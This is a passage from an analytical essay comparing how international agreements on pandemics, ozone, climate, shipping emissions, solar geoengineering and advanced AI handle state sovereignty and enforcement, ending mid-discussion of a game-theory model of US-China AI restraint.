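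A later WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that most available evidence pointed to an animal source, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or the information the group wanted about the Wuhan laboratories. Other governments had also withheld intelligence reports. WHO's investigators had no treaty right to enter suspect sites in Wuhan, unlike the OPCW's inspectors in Syria, although the Syrian government could obstruct those inspectors.

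### Governments that ignored WHO's advice

*What if states don't listen?* argues that national control over epidemics badly hampered WHO's response to COVID-19, and it quotes leaders of the worst-hit countries. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, promoted hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, after trials had found it did not help COVID-19 patients. India's governing party congratulated its leaders on beating the disease a few weeks before the Delta variant overwhelmed the country's hospitals. Both quotations illustrate poor leadership, but neither shows a government rejecting a particular WHO recommendation.

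Some governments also did well by ignoring WHO. In early 2020 it advised against general travel restrictions, and it did not recommend widespread public mask-wearing until June. Taiwan and New Zealand restricted travel from China early, and both had very few deaths that year. They are islands, so other countries could not easily have copied them. Even so, if WHO had been able to enforce its advice in February 2020, it might have made these governments keep their borders open.

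### The Pandemic Agreement

In response to COVID-19, the World Health Assembly adopted a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025 (WHO, 2025). A committee had approved the text a day earlier by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Unlike the Health Regulations, the agreement will bind only states that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

The text, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces, covers most stages of a pandemic. Each party must:

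- plan for preventing and detecting outbreaks, including through safer laboratories;
- strengthen its health system and its regulation of new medicines;
- attach conditions to public research money that promote fair access to the resulting products;
- encourage companies to share technology with manufacturers in poorer countries, on terms that both sides accept;
- consider setting aside some of the vaccines, tests and treatments it buys for countries that cannot get enough.

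Most of these duties have qualifications such as "as appropriate" or "subject to the availability of resources", so it would be hard to prove that a state had broken one. The parties will set up a body to help states carry out the agreement, but it must be "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations. Disputes go to arbitration only if the states involved agree. A party can give notice after two years and leave a year later.

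Under Article 22, WHO has no authority "to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, and it cannot require travel bans, vaccination or lockdowns. Governments included this clause to answer a widespread fear that the treaty would let WHO run national health policy.

The agreement also leaves out the stronger investigative powers that the independent panel had wanted. It would not let WHO enter a country after a suspicious outbreak or force a government to hand over patient records, so WHO would still need the government's cooperation to find the cause of another outbreak like COVID-19.

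### The unfinished annex

The most specific bargain in the agreement resembles the influenza framework of 2011. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs, and manufacturers that joined the system would share what they made from them. In a pandemic emergency, each of these manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they were produced. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

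Manufacturers produced about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. A fifth of that would have been 2.2 billion doses, more than twice as many as COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, delivered that year. But supplying that many would have required every manufacturer to take part and governments to allow the exports. In 2021 India halted most vaccine exports during its Delta wave, which deprived COVAX of its main supplier. A contract between WHO and a company would not stop a government from blocking exports again.

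The Assembly left the details to an annex, and states cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted it. Negotiators were due to finish in May 2026 but asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026) gives the Assembly of May 2027 as the new target. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Delegates reported significant progress and planned three more rounds between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Even if the talks succeed, 60 states will probably take years to ratify the agreement.

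The main dispute is over what users of a genetic sequence should have to give in return. Rich countries want people to be able to use the sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries object that nobody could then trace which company had used a sequence, so they would be giving up their data with no guarantee of vaccines. Indonesia made much the same complaint in 2006.

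Open access can speed up research. The American company Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the genome's release. But a registration rule need not be a serious obstacle. GISAID, a database whose users have to identify themselves, became one of the main places where scientists shared coronavirus sequences. A duty to pay or donate is more likely to slow research, because companies might avoid the system if its terms were too expensive.

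Several more basic questions were also still open in the autumn. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that delegates were still discussing which germs the system should cover and whether to exclude influenza, and had not settled which laboratories and databases could take part.

### The American withdrawal

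President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In the order, he accused WHO of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and giving in to political influence from its members. He also complained of "unfairly onerous payments" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2025). According to the same article, the United States provided about 15 per cent of WHO's funding while producing about 26 per cent of the world's economic output. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice.

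The United States says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the pandemic agreement. Trump's order had also ended American participation in negotiations on the agreement.

The administration made its sovereignty argument most directly against the 2024 amendments to the Health Regulations, in which WHO's members added a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". Most states had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., rejected them a day before the deadline. They said the amendments would interfere with the country's sovereign right to make its own health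 policy and could let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions.

The amended Regulations do not support the claim about lockdowns. They still define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice and recognise each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. WHO's advice can put political pressure on a government, but the United States had often resisted that pressure during COVID-19.

The rejection was lawful and simple because the Regulations allow any state to refuse an amendment. It also shows that reassurances about sovereignty can achieve little. The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement explicitly denied WHO power over national law, but the United States still stayed out. Its absence affects the annex mainly through supply, because American companies could sign contracts with WHO but their government could still restrict exports.

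### Weak powers or an unfair exchange?

One explanation for these failures is that WHO had too little power. *What if states don't listen?* attributes them to a system of largely voluntary cooperation, and China's conduct supports this view. A right to see the early patient records and visit the laboratories could have helped settle where the virus came from while the evidence was fresh. China was not asking for cheaper vaccines in return for access, so a fairer exchange would not have solved the problem.

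WHO's willingness to criticise governments publicly may matter as well as its legal powers. It had fewer powers in 2003, when its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China's handling of SARS and WHO advised against travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong. China dismissed its health minister that April and began to report many more cases. In January 2020 WHO praised China in public while its officials complained in private about missing data. Public criticism might have got WHO more information under the existing rules, but it could also have lost WHO the cooperation it had.

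The power to compel would have been even less useful in the dispute with Indonesia. WHO might have forced Indonesia to hand over its samples, but Indonesians would still have lacked vaccines. Their government would also have had a reason to look less hard for new cases, which could have left fewer samples to obtain. The 2011 Framework gave poor countries benefits in return for looking for cases.

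The unfair exchange therefore better explains the trouble over samples, and weak powers better explain the failed inquiry into the virus's origin. Neither explains why governments wasted February 2020, when they had a public warning and nobody was asking them to give anything away. Rich countries also used their sovereignty as freely as poor ones, by closing borders, reserving vaccines and restricting exports.

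### A much deadlier pandemic

COVID-19 was far from a threat to civilisation. WHO estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's population. If a virus spread as easily as COVID-19 and killed even half as large a share of its patients as H5N1 did in Indonesia, hospitals, food supplies and power stations might fail because their workers were ill or afraid to leave home.

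*What if states don't listen?* predicts that unwilling states would be a far greater problem in a pandemic that could kill billions. Each refusal to cooperate would do more harm, but refusals might be less common. Leaders could play down COVID-19 because most people survived it, but few could play down a disease that killed 40 per cent of those it infected. Many governments would close their borders without advice from WHO.

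Fear would probably make other kinds of cooperation worse. Governments restricted vaccine exports during COVID-19, and they would have much stronger reasons to do so if a disease threatened to destroy their societies. A promise to hand over 20 per cent of production might be broken within the first month. The government of the country where the outbreak began would also expect harsher travel bans, and it would have more to hide if the virus had escaped from one of its laboratories.

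Only the country where an outbreak starts has to report it promptly. If each government had a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the world would get an early warning nine times out of ten. With the same odds, a rule that every state had to keep would almost certainly fail. Other countries can also detect a hidden outbreak by testing travellers or sewage. But a virus that spread before it caused symptoms could already be in many countries by then, and each would have to contain it.

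## Ozone and climate: trade penalties against voluntary pledges

Experts disagree about whether climate change is an existential risk. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that climate change had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential within a century, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes, including warming above 3°C, so nobody could safely rule out a global collapse.

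The treaties on climate and on the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, come close to a controlled comparison of two treaty designs, because both address harm that depends on the world's total emissions and largely the same governments negotiated them. The ozone treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out, while the main climate treaty lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it. The comparison is imperfect because replacing a few chemicals is much cheaper than replacing coal, oil and gas.

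### How the Montreal Protocol works

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

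The treaty caps each country's production and consumption of the listed chemicals at a percentage of their levels in a base year. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, which a government can work out from factory and customs records. Rich countries first had to hold their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut both to 25 per cent of those levels in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from a few essential uses.

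The original text required only a 50 per cent cut. It also made an unusual exception to the consent rule: the parties can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, if that majority includes most of the richer parties voting and most of the poorer ones. The new schedule binds every party, including those that voted against it. In practice the parties have always agreed on schedules by consensus, but a reluctant government knows that it could lose a vote. Adding a new chemical to the list requires an amendment, which each state can decline to ratify.

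Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay each cut by ten years. Richer countries pay into a Multilateral Fund, which has provided more than $4 billion for the extra costs of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. If a poorer country reports that it cannot comply because this help has fallen short, the other countries must consider its case before starting non-compliance proceedings against it.

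The current trade rules appear in UNEP's *Article 4*, from the UN Environment Programme, which hosts the treaty's secretariat. The parties agreed to:

- stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990;
- stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993;
- stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-parties;
- discourage exports of the technology for making them.

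These bans made staying out more costly as more countries joined, because outsiders could trade the chemicals only with each other. The treaty could take effect only once at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so non-parties lost access to a large market from the start. The economist Scott Barrett attributes much of the treaty's wide membership to the trade threat. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the treaty's schedule. The rules allow trade with a non-party if the parties find that it complies.

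A party can leave on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but it would then face the same bans as any other non-party. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and no state has left. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific assessment expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The parties have also dealt with a large country that missed its deadline. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs by 1996 because its economy had collapsed. Other governments helped pay to close its factories and restricted its CFC exports in the meantime. Russia ended production in 2000.

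### The illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, found that somebody was probably making CFC-11 illegally. Countries had reported almost no production for years, yet average emissions in 2014–2016 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year (about 25 per cent) above the 2002–2012 average, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*.

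Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. Scientists traced the air with weather models and attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The source of the rest of the rise is uncertain, partly because many industrial regions had no station near enough to measure their emissions.

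China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and increase the penalties for illegal producers, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes (26 per cent) between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. Rigby's *Rapid reduction in CFC-11 emissions globally and from China* reports that emissions from China fell at the same time. The timing suggests that Chinese enforcement worked, although air samples cannot show why a factory stopped production.

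Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal Protocol" and said the treaty appeared to have passed, according to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado. A defiant government would have been a harder test. In this case, private firms had used the gas in breach of Chinese law, China had no strategic reason to protect them, and other countries did not have to threaten trade sanctions.

The episode is stronger evidence that verification from outside a country is useful. Foreign scientists detected the violation and located much of it without China's permission to inspect anything. This method works only if a violation releases something that travels far enough for outsiders to measure, which a secret germ laboratory may not do.

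### Cheap substitutes and few producers

The Montreal Protocol had an advantage that a climate treaty lacks. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont, an American firm, made about a quarter. Governments could therefore control most of the supply by regulating a few dozen factories, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost every power station, vehicle and steelworks.

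The United States, which had the largest CFC industry, also had little reason to free ride, because it stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion.

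But the substitutes became cheap partly because of the treaty. DuPont had cut back its research on them around 1980 because they would cost more than CFCs and customers had no reason to buy them. Once governments agreed to cut CFCs, companies had a guaranteed market for substitutes, and costs fell faster than many in the industry had predicted.

The parties have since applied the same design to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of greenhouse gases. HFCs replaced CFCs in many products and do not destroy ozone, but a tonne of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, traps as much heat over a century as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires most rich countries to reduce HFCs to 15 per cent of a baseline by 2036, and gives poorer countries until the 2040s to make similar cuts. More than 160 parties have ratified it, including China and the United States, although its ban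 on trading HFCs with non-parties does not begin until 2033.

This record suggests that substitutes and money can persuade most countries to join a treaty before any trade penalty applies, though governments knew that the ban was coming. The trade restrictions were also meant to keep countries from staying outside the ozone treaty and attracting the factories that others were closing. Cheap substitutes would have made this less profitable, but the CFC-11 case shows that some firms will keep using a banned chemical to save money even when substitutes exist.

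The parties also considered banning imports of goods that non-parties had made with CFCs but that no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. They concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer cannot tell from a circuit board how the factory cleaned it. Trade restrictions based on the carbon dioxide emitted in production would face the same difficulty with nearly all traded goods.

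### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding greenhouse gas targets for rich countries but none for developing countries, including China and India. The rich countries were to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012.

A country that emitted more than its target allowed would have the excess, plus 30 per cent, deducted from its allowance for the next period. For example, a country that was allowed 500 million tonnes in the first period and emitted 600 million would lose 130 million tonnes from its next allowance. A country over its target would also lose the right to sell emission permits and have to submit a plan for returning to compliance.

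This penalty had three weaknesses:

- A country had to agree to its target for the next period, so it could bargain for a looser one to make up for the penalty, or accept no target at all.
- No further penalty existed for a country that failed to make the larger cut.
- Kyoto required an amendment to make any such penalty legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the government gave a year's notice that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Its environment minister said that meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, largely for permits from other countries. The withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, so Canada avoided the penalty for missing its target. Canada also faced no trade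 ban for leaving, although it would have faced one for leaving the Montreal Protocol.

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set those targets took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

Kyoto had some success. All 36 countries that took a full part in the first period met their targets, though some did so by buying permits. The closure of Soviet-era factories had already reduced emissions in eastern Europe, and the financial crisis of 2008 reduced them elsewhere. Compliance also tends to be high among a treaty's members when the most reluctant countries can stay out.

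### Why Paris lets states set their own targets

The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave up negotiated targets to get nearly every country to join. China and India would not accept binding cuts imposed from outside, and President Barack Obama knew that a treaty with binding American targets would not get the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. Each party instead writes its own pledge. Parties are legally required to submit a new pledge every five years and report on it, but not to achieve its targets.

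Under the Paris Agreement, a committee helps countries that fall behind on their obligations. It must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it cannot impose fines or trade restrictions. The negotiators hoped that regular public reports would embarrass governments into doing more, and that each government would promise more as it saw others act.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
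|---|---|---|---|
| Who must meet binding limits | All parties, poorer ones later | Rich parties | Nobody |
| Who sets the targets | The parties together | The parties together, country by country | Each party for itself |
| Result of missing a target | Help, warnings or loss of treaty rights | A larger cut in the next period | No penalty |
| Treaty's penalty for staying out | Trade bans | None | None |

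Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's latest projections. The world would warm by 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, by 2.6°C if countries fulfilled their pledges, and by about 2.1°C if they also met their longer-term net-zero targets. The Paris Agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C. To return to 1.5°C by the end of the century with the smallest overshoot that UNEP considered, the world would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

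When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming, and the outlook has since improved. Cheap solar panels, batteries and electric cars explain much of the improvement, but it is hard to know how much the agreement contributed to their spread. As with CFCs, countries have acted faster where substitutes became affordable.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. President Donald Trump, who has called climate change a hoax, also ordered it to leave the 1992 UN convention under which the agreement was made. When UNEP criticised American policy in 2025, the State Department replied that environmental agreements "must not place undue burdens" on the country, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025).

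American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. When the US left the Paris Agreement, UNEP stopped counting its pledge, which narrowed the apparent gap between what countries had pledged and what their policies would achieve. A weakness of the Paris design is that a country can close the gap between its pledge and its policies by withdrawing the pledge.

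### The European border charge

The European Union is using import charges to put pressure on other countries without their consent. It makes its own factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, and in January 2026 it began to extend this cost to imports of cement, steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will have to buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. The full charge will apply from 2034.

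Suppose the European carbon price is €80 a tonne and a foreign mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. The charge would be €160 a tonne of steel. If the mill's own government already charged €30 a tonne of carbon dioxide, the European charge would fall to €100 and that government would collect the other €60. Exporting countries therefore have a reason to tax carbon themselves. China has extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and India and Turkey are setting up markets of their own, though all three also had domestic reasons.

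The charge depends on the European Union's sovereign authority over its own market. India and China call it protectionism, and Russia has challenged it at the World Trade Organization. Its reach is limited because officials must estimate emissions inside foreign factories, and a country that sells little to Europe can ignore it. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a wider "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on outsiders.

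### The shipping levy

A charge on ships would reach further, because ports can enforce a common rule on any ship that enters, whatever flag it flies. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved the Net-Zero Framework in April 2025, with support from 63 member states. Ships would have to lower their emissions per unit of energy to meet two targets, one stricter than the other. They would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two targets and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* puts the revenue at $10–15 billion a year, which would subsidise clean fuel and help poorer countries.

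Before that October's vote on adopting the plan, the American government warned that countries supporting it could face sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa limits for crews. It also threatened to sanction individual officials. On 17 October, IMO members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025).

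The Montreal Protocol used access to large markets to penalise countries that refused a common rule. The United States reversed this method by using access to its own market to threaten countries that supported such a rule. Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2026 that "there is no global government" and that he would allow no global taxes.

Besides the American threats, the plan faced opposition from Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil exporters, and Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, threatened to break with the rest of the European Union. IMO rules let states that together have more than half the world's registered tonnage overturn a decision by objecting in writing. This gives great influence to countries like Liberia and Panama, where foreign owners register many of their ships. Liberia opposed the plan in 2025, and by May 2026 both countries were supporting American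 efforts to consider alternatives, according to the State Department's account in Schuler (2026), *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*.

The talks failed again on 4 December 2026, and members put off adoption until October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. They also agreed to consider a weaker text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes. It would begin with a single target, and members would negotiate the level later. A company that missed the target could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might profit from the investment.

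No charge can now begin before 2029, and until then most shipowners have little financial reason to change fuels. In Singapore in October, sustainable methanol cost $48.47 per gigajoule and conventional fuel oil cost $22.78, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). The ozone negotiators never had to close such a large price gap across a whole industry's fuel supply.

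### The International Court of Justice

After the December talks, Tuvalu, a Pacific state that rising seas may make uninhabitable, said it was prepared to go to international courts. It could cite a July 2025 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, unanimously held that states have a legal duty to prevent serious harm to the climate. A government cannot set whatever target it likes under the Paris Agreement, because its pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the harmful conduct and pay compensation.

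The Court also found that part of this duty comes from customary law, which binds states whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. That part still binds the United States after its departure from the Paris Agreement. This finding narrows the consent rule more than any climate treaty has.

But the opinion is advisory, and the Court can give a binding judgment against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. If a state ignores a binding judgment, the winner can ask the Security Council to enforce it, but any permanent member can veto enforcement. The opinion will probably matter most in national courts, which can give orders to their own governments.

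### Solar geoengineering: one state acting for all

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. In the most studied method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form a thin haze of reflective droplets. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 produced such a haze and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme that started small would cost about $2.25 billion a year on average over its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford.

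Cutting emissions requires many countries to act, but one country could change the temperature for everyone. Sovereignty is a problem here because a state may do so without the consent of the rest. Suppose that 20 states could run a programme to change the global temperature, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of deciding to do so. The chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, even though each would probably decide against it.

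Other countries might suffer from that decision. The haze could change rainfall, including the monsoons on which Asian farmers depend, and would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. If a war or a pandemic suddenly ended a large programme, most of the warming it had hidden would return within a decade or two, when governments were least able to cope.

The project would be harder for a state acting alone than its price suggests. The state would need a fleet of specially built aircraft and have to keep them flying for decades. Other governments would see the flights and could impose sanctions or attack the airfields. A small country could hardly continue against serious opposition, but a great power probably could.

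No international body has clear authority to approve or stop such a programme. A 1976 treaty bans changing the environment as a weapon, but does not forbid changing it for peaceful purposes. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called for restraint, but their decision is not legally binding and the United States is not a party to the convention. The Security Council could order most states to stop, but a permanent member could veto an order against itself.

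Governments at the UN Environment Assembly have twice failed to agree even on a study of geoengineering. In 2019, Switzerland and several other countries proposed that UNEP assess geoengineering and ways to govern it. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposal, and its sponsors withdrew it. In February 2024, Switzerland proposed an expert group to examine solar geoengineering. African countries and some others wanted the Assembly to support a ban on its use and feared that an expert group would make the technology seem more acceptable. The United States and others wanted to leave room for research. Switzerland withdrew that proposal as well.

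## Advanced AI: enforceable proposals and what governments accepted

With advanced AI, as with solar geoengineering, one actor could endanger everybody, though here the actor would probably be a company. Many researchers worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every intellectual task, because they fear that nobody could control it. Some of them have drafted agreements to prevent it, with inspectors and penalties, but governments accepted far weaker measures in 2026.

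### What an enforceable agreement would need

Developers train an AI model by feeding it huge quantities of text and other data and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its answers improve. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetical steps it takes, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips for months. The chips are expensive and only a few companies can make them, so governments can count them more easily than researchers or ideas.

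An agreement that used chips to control AI would need four things:

- a limit on the size of training runs;
- a declaration of the chips and data centres in each country;
- inspection, to check the declarations and find out what the chips are doing;
- an answer to states that refuse to join or that break the rules.

Chips would serve as the point of control for AI, as uranium was meant to for nuclear weapons in the American plan of 1946, but they would work less well. Most chips in data centres have ordinary commercial uses. A finished model is a computer file, which a thief can copy without removing the original, and better training methods let the same chips produce a more capable model each year. According to *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian summary of an article in the magazine of that name, states built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies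 build AI faster than governments can regulate it.

Engineers have proposed building some of the checks into the chips themselves. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes several methods. One would verify a chip's location, which the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require for advanced American chips. The chip could exchange timed messages with a server at a known place. If the reply arrived within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Another method, offline licensing, would make a chip stop working without a valid licence. A third would restrict each chip's network connections so that nobody could join thousands of chips into one large cluster.

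These methods would not work on chips that companies have already sold without them, and a government with physical possession of a chip might learn to defeat them. They also require trust, because whoever issues the licences can switch off another country's computers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, to answer suspicions that its chips contained hidden controls, which Nvidia denied. A licence that both the American and Chinese governments had to approve might be more acceptable to China, but either government could then shut down the other's data centres by withholding approval.

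### The MIRI draft

One earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

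The first main provision limits training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The ban would prohibit training runs of a size that was already common. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an American one, took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model.

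Under the second provision, the coalition's police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

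By a rough calculation, sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to pass the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. This assumes that each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers often use for training, and that a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Less precise arithmetic could halve these times. Under this limit, a small hidden cluster could therefore carry out runs that need approval, but it would take years to carry out a banned one.

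A government would need about 1,000 H100s to complete a banned run in a month. The chips would cost around $30 million and use roughly as much electricity as a large office building, so they could easily go unnoticed in satellite images and power records. The coalition would therefore have to know where nearly all the chips were.

Inspectors would start with constant physical access to monitored sites, where they would first check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips would later allow fewer inspections and a wider range of safe uses.

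The third provision restricts research, because a limit on computing power becomes weaker as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, then after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, more than outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The draft would forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can develop a new method with modest computers and need not publish it.

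An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. They could add other powerful states, but the draft keeps the number small so that the Council can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, and each of the two leading states could gather its own intelligence on the other. Most countries would have to obey rules that two governments had written. This is even more unequal than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which gives special status to five states.

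For states that refuse to join, the draft begins with incentives, such as security and access to computing for permitted uses. The coalition could then ban sales of chips and chip-making equipment to them, and impose sanctions and visa bans. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt its project. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join once the United States and China have agreed. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

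These penalties could work against most countries, but nobody could use them safely against the United States or China. If either left, the agreement would probably end. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and they propose building up to the agreement in stages. They also concede that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, putting secrets at risk, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian government, though they think the current race creates more of these opportunities.

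### When mutual restraint is rational

Both governments would have to want such an agreement. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most capable AI is the rational choice for each. In a second, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can check. Like MIRI, they treat the United States and China as the two states that matter most.

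Whether restraint is rational depends on how dangerous each government believes the race to be. Suppose two countries can race or hold back, and winning the race is worth 100 to a country while losing it is worth nothing. If both hold back, each gets 50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 from each country's result. The table gives one country's average result for two chances of catastrophe. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact size.

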